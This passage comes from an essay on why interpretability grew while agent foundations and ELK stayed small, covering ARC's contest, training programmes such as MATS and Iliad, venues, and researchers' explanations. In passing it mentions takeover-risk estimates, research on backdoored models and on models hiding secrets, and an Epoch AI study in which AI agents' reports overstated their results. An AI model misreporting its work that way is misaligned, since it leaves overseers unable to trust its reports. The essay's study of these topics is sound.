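- **Anomaly detection.** Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. Winer can't say how it would work, and it is mostly on hold.

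The last of these is closest to ELK, because it is meant to catch a model that gets a good result for the wrong reason. ARC therefore made its agenda easier to score and divide by working on the part furthest from the original question. That may be the right order to solve the problem in, but contest entries count as progress on ELK only if ARC can complete the remaining steps.

In 2025, before the contest, David Matolcsi criticized ARC's agenda and described obstacles in it, including some to estimating low probabilities. Winer replies that much of what ARC now considers central came later, but his own list shows that large gaps remain.

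Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour through training. He gives this less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, but nobody knows whether the same holds for patterns that training finds in trillions of weights.

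He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent, and estimates that its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027, so a funder can check in a year whether the bet still looks reasonable. His 2021 odds for the builder-breaker method were much better, but they were for a different goal and had no date.

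Christiano also expects ARC to grow rapidly. If it does, its well-known founder and new hiring will explain some of the growth, so growth alone won't show that the better-defined problem attracts and keeps researchers.

### AI systems as researchers

AI systems did much of the work in the 2026 contest. Claude wrote every line of code for 504aldo, who chose the directions and decided what to submit. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page report, said they had not edited a single line of code during the competition. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. ARC encouraged this use of AI and wanted to learn whether AI-written entries would give it ideas that apply more widely.

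A clear score suits such systems because they can try a change, read the result and try again hundreds of times. That also meant a newcomer with no position in the field could reach the top ten within weeks, which would have been very unlikely when entrants had to write and test everything themselves.

It is less clear that these entrants became researchers. One said that AI had done most of their work, and that they would have liked to understand the concepts well enough to suggest new ones. Pepper's team ran about ninety experiments on a learned component, then deleted it and found that it had used 61 per cent of the computation and contributed nothing. jamesrahenry concluded that people should run this kind of test on the program they submit, not on the design they had in mind.

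AI systems do worse when they have to come up with a new idea or judge whether one is good. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Even with thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Their reports overstated the results. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis et al. gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

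Epoch AI's task also had a measurable outcome, so a score isn't enough by itself. One difference is that ARC had already given contestants a good method to improve. 504aldo built on that method, cumulant propagation, and four searches through about 25 other papers found no other methods that helped.

If ARC repeated its 2022 contest now, AI systems could write thousands of ELK proposals, and ARC's researchers would have to work out which ones deserved attention. Judgement would be the scarce resource, as it already is in agent foundations. Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's technical work as possible, but he also thinks conceptual research by AI may remain superficially impressive "slop" when people most need that research. He therefore wants to work out the concepts early enough to turn them into problems that AI systems can help to solve.

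## Mentors, training programmes and academic venues

Newcomers to a research field need mentors and somewhere to publish work that employers can judge. A shortage of either can limit growth even when many people want to join. Training programmes have published enough about their applicants and mentors for a rough comparison.

### How newcomers learn interpretability

MATS is a research fellowship that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe as a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. Abram Demski offered to supervise work on trust between reasoners there. Each fellow joins a *stream*, made up of one mentor or a small team and the fellows they have chosen. The mentor helps define a project and meets the fellows at least once a week. MATS provides money, an office and a research manager who checks on progress.

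In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that it had accepted 63 of 429 applicants. It considered mentors' time the limiting constraint, and 95 per cent of mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects. Money was short too, so MATS gave places to the mentors it thought would make the best use of them. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a new one got any. This is sensible for a single programme, but it favours research areas that already have experienced mentors.

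Interpretability featured in 52 per cent of that cohort's final presentations, and MATS planned to reduce that share. It worried about accidentally steering the whole field, since it was training about 60 people when AI safety had roughly 500 technical researchers. Interpretability's large share probably reflected who volunteered to mentor more than whom MATS preferred. MATS said it had turned down only about two of the people who offered to mentor in the previous programme, in summer 2023.

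Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs the best-documented stream. His applicants spend 12 to 20 hours on a research problem of their choice and send him a write-up. In 2025 he planned to invite about 32 of them to a five-week online phase ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. About eight would then spend 12 weeks writing papers in person, and he would give each pair an hour and a half of his time each week. Five of the eight fellows in his previous cohort had little interpretability experience when they started.

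By August 2025 Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. MATS's *Neel Nanda* now gives the number of fellows as about 60. Nearly all the recent fellows have published a conference paper as joint first author. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists many of his papers with junior co-authors at ICLR and ICML. One of these papers examines whether sparse autoencoders, among the field's most popular tools, are useful.

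Nanda distinguishes the daily work of coding and running experiments from research taste, which includes choosing a good problem, designing an experiment that would settle it and knowing when to give up. He thinks taste takes a long time to acquire, because the feedback on it is poor, but very little time to use. A mentor can therefore supply it in a short weekly meeting, and fellows can spend the rest of the week on experiments. This is harder in a conceptual agenda, where a newcomer has less to do between meetings.

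Newcomers can learn the basic techniques before they need a mentor. ARENA, a five-week course in London, trains a whole class at once, like the phage course at Cold Spring Harbor. It devotes one week to interpretability. Participants use TransformerLens and study the IOI circuit, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs. ARENA received 571 applications for its course in May and June 2026, and 26 people finished it. Their average self-rating for identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10, and they estimated that learning the whole course alone would have taken them almost ten weeks.

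ARENA's participants were hardly beginners, however. Twelve of the 26 had doctorates or were studying for them, and eight had already worked on AI safety. Six had full-time jobs in the field to start after the course, but all had secured them before it began.

### From trainee to mentor

Arthur Conmy's career shows how one generation of interpretability researchers trained the next. He co-wrote the IOI study at Redwood Research with four others. In July 2023 he received $52,000 to work with Nanda for six months, according to the grant notice *Arthur Conmy*. The IOI study had left open why its circuit contains Negative Name Movers, the heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, and Conmy was investigating this question when he applied.

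According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy went through the MATS programme himself. He now works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, has his own MATS stream, and interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda can't take. MATS credits him with leading research on extracting hidden knowledge from specially trained models. This was the experiment by Cywiński and colleagues on models with secrets, so interpretability's training system also produced some of the work descended from ELK.

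Joseph Bloom followed a similar path. Nanda mentored him in the winter 2023–24 cohort, and he later mentored for LASR, another training programme. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he also maintained TransformerLens, wrote a software package for sparse autoencoders, and became head of model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute. These tools probably helped more newcomers than he could have mentored himself.

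Two careers are too few to estimate what share of fellows become mentors, the most important number in the growth model. Conmy had also co-written a leading paper before he worked with Nanda, so he might have become a mentor without the grant. The grant was also outside support. Companies and governments now pay several interpretability mentors, but charitable funding helped train some of them.

### Mentors for agent foundations and ELK

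MATS offered a theory track in autumn 2026, with streams on subjects including agent foundations, AI welfare, ARC's mathematical work and Simplex's study of belief states. It asked applicants for "serious mathematical maturity" and written evidence of hard formal work. Demski's stream also requires philosophy. MATS describes fit for that stream as roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", so someone with moderate skill in both would fit better than someone strong in one and very weak in the other. MATS says a specialist in just one could still be an acceptable fit.

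Entry requirements vary. ARC asks for a strong mathematical background, and Simplex's stream is open to experienced programmers as well as researchers. A stream on how agents model, threaten and merge with one another requires no qualifications beyond very clear and curious thinking.

A theory mentor doesn't necessarily spend much more time on each newcomer. By default, Demski meets each fellow for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting, so six hours a week would be enough for four fellows. In Nanda's stream, the same time is enough for eight fellows working in four pairs. This twofold difference per mentor is far smaller than the gap in staff between the programmes.

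The number of mentors matters more. When Nanda has too many good candidates, Conmy and others can take some. Five people who did not get into the final phase of one of his cohorts found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten more turn their sprint projects into papers. If Demski has too many, there may be no other mentor working on the same questions who could take them.

Plenty of people want to do theory. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for summer 2026:

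| | Empirical track | Theory track |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,683 | 687 |
| Reached review by mentors | 638 | 229 |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 147 | 75 |
| Received an offer | 107 | 36 |

About 5 per cent of theory applicants received offers, compared with 6 per cent of empirical ones. Mentors ranked a larger share of the theory applicants they reviewed (33 per cent against 23), but only 48 per cent of those they ranked got offers, compared with 73 per cent in the empirical track. This suggests a shortage of places more than of good candidates. But applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 may have joined empirical projects. The theory track also covers much more than agent foundations.

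Vanessa Kosoy has mentored at MATS and through the PIBBSS summer fellowship. In the 2026 PIBBSS stream, fellows were to study the learning-theoretic agenda from a reading list and recorded lectures, then choose a project from a list and work on it alone or in a group. They had to finish with a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The best might get a paid position at CORAL, Kosoy's research group, if it had the money. The agenda therefore has teaching materials and suitable projects, but a forum post helps an applicant for academic jobs less than a conference paper does.

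Theoretical research has produced mentors where it overlaps with experiments on neural networks. *Applying to MATS* lists Timaeus and Simplex among organisations started by former fellows. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus was a MATS mentor by the winter of 2023–24, and Simplex now has a stream. Mathematical researchers can therefore train their successors, at least when fellows can measure something in a network within weeks.

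### What happens to former fellows

By August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni, and it said that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. That percentage covers every research area, so it can't show whether interpretability fellows were more likely to stay than theorists.

The results of surveys of former fellows also depend on who replies. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, though more than a third of that group were working independently instead of in a job or internship. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if nobody who didn't reply was doing alignment research, to 90 per cent, if they all were.

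Fellows' accounts suggest that reputation matters as well as skill. In a 2025 survey by MATS, 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. A mentor's reference is especially valuable in this field because employers know the mentors well.

At the start of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 24 per cent of fellows said that without it they would probably have done alignment research alone, and another 13 per cent said they would have done it with another mentor. The programme's own effect is hard to measure because it admits the people who seem most likely to succeed.

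But selection is also quite inaccurate, which could make the programme's effect easier to measure. MATS (2026) reports that information from applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Some applicants who narrowly missed out must therefore have been much like those who narrowly got in. In summer 2026 MATS put 63 people on its waiting list. Comparing their careers with those of the lowest-ranked people who got offers would give much better evidence than another alumni survey, and MATS could do it separately for theory and interpretability.

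### How interpretability papers reached the conferences

Chris Olah's circuits work was new in computer vision, but language researchers were already probing networks, studying individual neurons and sometimes changing activations to see the effect. They also had to fight for recognition. Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR, the leading vision conference, as any of the language conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ACL gave interpretability a track at its main conference that year.

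The mechanistic researchers who moved into language research in 2021, many of them from outside the field, could have used these venues but mostly kept to forums and invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed academic publication because they feared it would help developers build more dangerous AI. Many language researchers didn't know the new community existed.

When mechanistic interpretability researchers did begin submitting to conferences, their experiments were easy to review. The IOI study, which appeared at ICLR in 2023, used a public model, a clearly scored task, and tests that others could repeat. Reviewers could ask for a better baseline without having an opinion about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

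Language researchers were less impressed by the novelty. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, complained that a 2023 paper ignored about five years of earlier work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Another, Jacob Andreas, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The boundary of what counted as mechanistic was also hard to defend technically. Nanda's guide to the field included activation patching but not the paper he credited for the technique, which used patching to edit a model's factual knowledge. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that whether a paper was called "mechanistic" often depended more on who wrote it than on its methods.

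Many of the critics later adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to practical reasons, such as students who wanted advisers and funders who wanted people to fund. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the dispute led to useful exchanges between the two groups, but wrote in 2025 that academia had not broadly adopted the label. A year later, Barez and colleagues wrote that separate language and vision communities had increasingly come together under the label, though the field's standards were still changing.

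Mechanistic researchers continued to prefer machine learning conferences and their own workshops to ACL's venues, partly because ACL used to restrict the sharing of papers before review. Exceptions include a paper by Conmy, Nanda and others on attention heads that suppress copying. The ACL Anthology's author page *Arthur Conmy* lists it in the proceedings of BlackboxNLP, the language community's interpretability workshop.

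When interpretability joined academic machine learning, it therefore gained reviewers, professors with students, and critics who knew the earlier literature. Agent foundations had no comparable community working on nearly the same problem under another name.

### Where theorists publish

Work on ELK reached academic conferences once it became experimental, when ICLR accepted the study by Burns and colleagues. ARC had published the original problem itself, and its own staff had judged the prize proposals. Agent foundations researchers publish mostly on forums, where review comes from whoever chooses to comment.

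Theory venues have accepted some of the work. TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, published the short paper on logical induction in 2017. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Andrew Critch's proof that programs like FairBot can cooperate even when they can search only a limited number of proofs. ARC's work on defending models against hidden backdoors appeared in 2025 at ITCS, a conference on theoretical computer science, and Kosoy spoke at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026. So academics can judge this work when it takes the form of a theorem in an established subject. An essay arguing that a definition of trust is the wrong one is harder to publish in these venues, though it may matter more to the agenda than another theorem.

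*An Alignment Journal*, a new peer-reviewed journal, aims to fill this gap by publishing foundational work that existing venues serve poorly. It will pay reviewers, credit them publicly and have them write summaries of the papers. In a later post on its policies, the journal says that workshops are expensive to attend, filter poorly for quality and don't give authors the formal publications that help careers. It says that forums are extremely fast, but that only the most popular posts are likely to get deep expert review.

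These complaints come from people who want to start a journal, but they fit the experience of ARC, which said that thoughtful outside criticism of its mathematical approach was very rare. Paying reviewers should make such criticism more common. The journal is less certain to help authors find jobs, because a hiring committee in mathematics or computer science may not know how much a paper published there should count. *The Alignment Journal* lists Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind PIBBSS, as its parent and ILIAD as a sister project, so its first authors and reviewers may come largely from the community that already reads the forums.

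### Building a training system for theory

ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research, was first held in summer 2024. Participants propose and lead many of the sessions, and those who need it can apply for travel and accommodation support. A five-day meeting can introduce people to possible collaborators, but it can't teach a newcomer enough to begin research. In 2026 the organisers added a course and a fellowship, which they developed from an earlier residency with PIBBSS.

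The Iliad Intensive is a course like ARENA, but with more mathematics and less programming. It usually lasts four weeks, with about six and a half hours of learning a day, and covers subjects such as learning theory, interpretability, agent foundations and AI debate. About 15 researchers wrote the materials. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants to the first cohort in April, a far larger share than ARENA or MATS accepts. It looks mainly for mathematical ability but doesn't require a doctorate. One person had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, and an organiser told them they would probably have got into the first cohort.

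Iliad scheduled six Intensives between April and November 2026. If they were all the size of the first, 96 people would take the course that year, many more than the handful of full-time researchers in each part of agent foundations. But most of them may choose subjects other than agent foundations, since the course covers alignment as a whole.

The Iliad Fellowship gives people about three months of supervised research. The autumn cohort received $6,000 a month for travel and housing, according to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026). MATS offers its next cohort a stipend of $6,400 a month plus housing, and up to $16,000 a month for computing in technical streams. An aspiring theorist can therefore now get support broadly similar to an interpretability researcher's, and needs less computing.

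Iliad (2026) later added three more fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, citing the number and quality of its applicants. It can add places much faster than it can add experienced theorists, so its mentors may soon have to choose between supervising more fellows and doing their own research. The first fellows finished in August 2026, so it will take a few years to see whether any become mentors.

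Former members of MIRI's agent foundations team had more trouble finding support. After MIRI decided to close the team in 2024, supporters set up AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network, and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of the team's researchers. The supporters received relatively little, and it seemed likely that the researchers would have to keep applying for money separately. Researchers who have to apply for their own salaries every year cannot easily promise anyone a supervised project. Some supporters hoped the team would agree on a shared agenda and a leader, while others thought its members should each follow their own ideas. Even without a shared agenda, a common employer could have handled the fundraising and given newcomers a place to work.

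The UK AI Security Institute tried to attract established academics instead. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million in fields including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory, cryptography and cognitive science, as well as interpretability. A professor of complexity theory who wins a grant already has students, a department and journals that will publish the proofs, so these grants can add mentors faster than a fellowship for beginners. However, the professor may return to other problems when the grant ends, or choose a question that suits complexity theorists but matters little for alignment.

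Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* in June that some of the institute's alignment researchers had left to found Sequent with people from Timaeus. Sequent is a nonprofit that will pursue several under-resourced approaches to making superintelligent AI safe. It could employ more theorists, but its founders already worked on alignment, so the field will grow only if they hire and train new people.

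## Researchers' own explanations of the difference

Researchers have also tried to explain the difference, mostly in forum posts and comments. They know what it is like to work on these problems, but nearly all of them have a stake in the answer.

### Traction and careers

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a post by a writer who goes by plex, compares interpretability with the space race, which took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Plex suggests that interpretability may have flourished for a similar reason, since a company that can see where its models are inefficient can build better ones. Researchers would then believe they were working on safety while their employers paid for better products.

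The comparison is loose. One commenter pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles and about as much went to spacecraft, which were of little use for nuclear weapons.

Another commenter knew of no major advance in AI capabilities that had depended on interpretability. They thought interpretability was popular because it is "an area where you can actually get traction", with well-scoped projects and a tight feedback loop. They wrote that most of the research that might help to align far more capable systems lacks these features and is "utterly soul grinding". They often argue that more people should take on the badly defined problems, so they didn't mean this as a defence of the field.

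Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought commercial incentives mattered because interpretability is the kind of alignment research that best trains people for an ordinary job as a machine learning engineer. He was confident that many young researchers choose it partly for that reason. He also thought companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to sponsor junior interpretability researchers because the companies know how to judge the work and expect some of the researchers to move on to building more capable models.

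One commenter in the thread doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope of converting them, or that this was why Neel Nanda could run his MATS stream. They found it plausible that newcomers want marketable skills, but said this was a very different claim from plex's. Another asked whether the cause might run the other way, with people who already know machine learning choosing the alignment research that uses it. Habryka granted that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom, but thought DeepMind would be less keen on its staff mentoring newcomers if machine learning researchers respected the results less.

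In a later review of the post, plex stood by the warning that interpretability could speed up AI development, but acknowledged that the commenters had found other reasons for interpretability's dominance. Traction and career value are hard to separate because the same features of the work produce both. For example, an experiment that gives a clear answer in a week is satisfying to run and easy to show to an employer.

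### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He begins with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", working on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He takes this as given, refers readers elsewhere for the arguments, and tries to explain how it happened.

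His main explanation is a selection model, which he illustrates with two hypothetical new graduates on short grants, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same few months on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on, and he keeps being paid by funders who can easily see that he is making progress on something, but not whether it matters.

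This can produce a large gap even if both problems attract the same number of newcomers. Suppose that 50 people start on each problem every year, and that 20 per cent of those working on Alice's problem stay for another year, compared with 80 per cent of those working on Bob's. With these invented numbers, Alice's group would settle at about 63 people and Bob's at about 250. Wentworth notes that the model would work the same way if the easy problems were the right ones.

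Wentworth also proposes a "flinching away" model, in which many newcomers avoid the hard part of a problem before anyone selects them out. In his example, a newcomer named Carol is reading about ELK when she realises that tampering with the sensors could make a failure undetectable, leaving researchers with nothing to learn from. She wonders whether the problem could be solved without relying on the sensors at all, can't see how to begin, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adding a simplifying assumption, or by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

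He proposes finding people who can make progress on the hard problems, since they would have no reason to quit or avoid them. He blames recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. He says these clubs mostly bring in ordinary science undergraduates, while the work requires roughly the level of a physics postdoc. In the discussion, he said he mainly meant knowing the large stock of applied mathematics that physicists can borrow from. He doesn't think the qualification itself matters, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. He wants people at this level to form a mostly separate community that rewards progress on the core problems, and names the ILIAD conference as a small example.

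When someone asked, Wentworth largely exempted interpretability from this criticism. He thought most interpretability work was poor, but that the field's incentives weren't too bad. He wrote that interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His account therefore explains why ELK stayed small better than it explains why interpretability grew.

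### Replies to Wentworth

Several people replied that working where progress is possible can be the right choice. The alignment researcher Leo Gao compared Wentworth with the language and vision researchers who had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. The networks did have the faults these critics described, but they were still progress towards general intelligence. Gao thought that at least 90 per cent of papers at a leading machine learning conference were useless for that purpose, yet the field moved alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that his complaint was that the bad work was the most popular, not that there was so much of it. Gao said this had been true of AI as well, since many academics disliked GPT-2 when it came out.

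Another commenter thought that clinging to a hard problem had done about as much damage as avoiding one. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be wrong, and someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on an irrelevant question. This is a serious difficulty for Wentworth's proposal, because a separate community would have to decide which problems were core before it could reward anyone for working on them.

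A commenter with figures from MATS also corrected his account of recruitment, writing that only about 20 per cent of its fellows in the previous four or so programmes had been undergraduates and about half had been working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, social media posts, an online course, LessWrong and a careers charity. These figures undermine his description of who enters the field, at least for MATS, but they don't show how many fellows have the mathematics he is looking for.

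The commenter Aysja doubted that physics was the right model. She thought the work required an unusual willingness to stay confused, and cited Darwin and Einstein as scientists who went years without publishable results on their main question. Someone else pointed out that funders can hardly tell whom to support if good work produces nothing they can evaluate for years.

The flinching model is the hardest part to test. One reader asked whether flinching ever happens, since people in this community gain respect by pointing out new difficulties. Another insisted that it does, and reported that five years earlier people had openly said the real problems were too hard and they had to eat. Wentworth's evidence is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of a puzzle game, *Baba Is You*, on their first attempt. They reportedly kept adding a convenient assumption and claiming that the level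 was impossible without it. The workshop suggests that the habit is real, but not that it determines which research topics people choose.

Wentworth also claims that anyone who is argued out of one excuse will promptly find another, so he can treat a researcher's disagreement as a further symptom. An observer would have trouble telling Alice from Carol, since both see no way forward on ELK and move to other work, but he attributes Alice's decision to correct judgement and Carol's to a reflex.

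Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, made a similar point with a parody in which a physicist turned alignment researcher writes a postmortem, perhaps to excuse his own programme's lack of empirical grounding. In a more serious post, he said he was flattered by the praise for ILIAD but uneasy about its role in an "alignment culture war". He found sparse autoencoders exciting and research on debate vitally important. He thought mathematical research on alignment was neglected and perhaps crucial, but that blanket dismissals antagonise people and make it harder to win support for that research. He also admitted that it may be too late for theory, or that theory may be unable to deliver.

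He quoted Adam Shai, whose group found belief states in small transformers, as saying that dissenters from the mainstream should turn their ideas into a concrete experiment or model, both to persuade others and to avoid fooling themselves. This advice suits ideas that researchers already know how to measure, but not yet problems like how an agent can trust its successor.

More recent hiring gives Wentworth's remedy mixed support. *Sequent*, the launch post of the nonprofit of the same name, reports that Murfet, one of the nonprofit's leaders, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, so alignment can attract people with the training Wentworth wants. But Sequent is putting several lines of research in one organisation because its founders expect them to benefit from mixing, which is close to the opposite of a separate community.

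### MIRI's effect on morale

Vanessa Kosoy thought Wentworth had left out the history of MIRI, which had defined and promoted agent foundations. Kosoy wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. MIRI's pessimism also weakened the motivation of anyone who half believed it, because if MIRI was right, nothing they did would matter. Kosoy considers the pessimism overconfident and criticises MIRI for insularity, poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research.

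MIRI's public statements may well have led outsiders to write off agent foundations. MIRI said in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that policy and communications would probably be a higher priority than research, and it closed the agent foundations team that June. But in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally said the team had been "a slam dunk at the time". The employee also said that a different, more ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Outsiders may have confused the two efforts, or mistaken a judgement about how little time was left for a judgement about the ideas.

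Morale can explain only part of the difference, however. Agent foundations stayed small throughout the almost ten years that MIRI supported it, and few people joined ARC in working on the problem behind ELK, even though ARC never gave up on it. MIRI's loss of hope probably made it harder for agent foundations to recover from losing its largest backer. Interpretability was spread across several companies and many universities, so no single group's change of mind could have discouraged everyone.

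### Ngo's criticism of pragmatic alignment

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, puts more of the blame on funders. In *What just happened?* (2026), he describes how Open Philanthropy, then the main philanthropic funder of AI safety, divided its money. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. The following year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million, so MIRI received less than a tenth of the total.

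In 2017, Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy wrote that agent foundations had not won much support among AI researchers, so it would not be very useful for attracting new people to the field. This is better evidence than most of the testimony because Dewey wrote it at the time to explain a decision. It also shows how a lack of legibility can perpetuate itself, since an agenda that gets little money because it attracts few people will then attract even fewer.

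More money would not necessarily have made agent foundations grow. Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected that MIRI had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, and that a larger grant might have paid for an attempt. Ngo replied that the plan was relatively safe because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

Ngo thinks academic habits make streetlighting worse, in theory as much as in experiment. He says that until recently, theorists of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) mostly studied cases simple enough to list every situation in a table, because theorems about those cases were easier to prove.

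His term "pragmatic alignment" covers people who justified their work by its expected effects on the world and seldom challenged colleagues who misused such arguments. His main example, in the next post in the series, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed it as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. It became a central ingredient of commercial chatbots, but he says the later steps mostly never came. He concludes that the distinction between alignment research and work on making AI more capable has lost most of its meaning. He considers agent foundations the only subfield that is reliably good to promote, because no other consistently aims at new scientific concepts. He thinks parts of interpretability also aim at them, but are hard to separate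 from the parts that might speed up AI development.

Jan Kulveit, who works on theories of agents made up of other agents, described how avoiding the pragmatic route hurt his group. In early 2023 the group saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, but chose not to publish them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble raising money and keeping staff. He wrote that the group might have grown and become better known if it had pursued those ideas.

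Ngo acknowledges that he could be "talking his book", since he has been an agent foundations researcher for two years, although he dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety. An early contributor, who supplied the main result behind the proof that programs like FairBot can cooperate, saw little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are building now. They described the subject as "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

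### How to tell the explanations apart

Most of these explanations are compatible, and several may be true at once. They do make some different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Traction | People join once they can test a question, even if the answer has no commercial use |
| Career value | Many interpretability researchers move to ordinary machine learning jobs, and fewer enter if those jobs become scarce |
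| Selection | People who start on hard problems leave sooner than others |
| Flinching | People drop the hard part almost at once, even with years of secure funding |
| MIRI's pessimism | Agent foundations lost recruits after MIRI's leaders gave up hope, and not before |
| Funders' preference for prestige | Conceptual work grows if it gets money without needing approval from machine learning researchers |

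ARC's 2026 contest somewhat supports the traction account, because it drew hundreds of entrants to a problem with little obvious commercial value. But the prize money may explain much of the turnout, and entering a contest is a far smaller commitment than choosing a career.

Longer grants would help to distinguish the selection model from the flinching model. If funders paid 20 people to work on ELK for two years without asking for results, most would stay with the hard problem under the selection model, but would soon move to an easier one under the flinching model. The commenter with figures from MATS was trying to arrange roughly this kind of support for one or two years, though for a different reason. Paul Christiano's return to ARC is a weaker test. In *Returning to ARC* he calls its agenda a bet that attacks the core difficulties "head-on", but a researcher with his reputation faces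 much less pressure than Alice to produce something within months.

Some researchers have also left interpretability. Daniel Tan moved to work on the behaviour of whole AI systems, partly because companies now surround their models with tools and other software, so studying a transformer alone reveals less and less about what they deploy. He wrote that he was leaving just as practical demonstrations of interpretability were starting to appear. His account suggests that some researchers care more about relevance to deployed systems than about a field's progress, though he may also have found his new experiments easier to run.

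People can report their own reasons for choosing a topic better than they can guess other people's, so Tan's account of his own decision deserves more weight than Wentworth's account of Carol's. Statements against the speaker's own interest also deserve extra weight, as when Wentworth defended the incentives in interpretability, an organiser of a theory conference defended mainstream research, and a contributor to agent foundations doubted its usefulness. People can also stay silent out of self-interest. Kosoy mostly avoided criticising MIRI while it was paying for the learning-theoretic work, although MIRI never asked for this restraint, and still found criticising it unnerving afterwards.

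Those who tried the conceptual agendas and left could say most about why the agendas stayed small, but few of them took part in these discussions. One who did take part had worked on the hard version of the problem several times, alone and without funding, for months at a stretch, and had burned out each time. They found Wentworth's account of the incentives grim but true, and felt that funders had failed them.

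## Whether fast feedback in interpretability tracked useful understanding

Several researchers attributed interpretability's popularity to traction, meaning that they could get clear answers quickly. Those answers can still be to the wrong questions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best case to examine because they took up much of the field's effort from 2023 onwards, had scores that researchers could improve quickly, and eventually faced practical tests.

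### What sparse autoencoders optimise

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. An SAE is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes a vector of activations a and rebuilds it approximately as

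â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M.

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for a feature, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, b is a constant, and M can exceed 100,000. Training adjusts the SAE to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ × (number of features whose f is above zero).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Many early versions penalised the sum of the f values instead of the number of active features, because the sum is easier to optimise.

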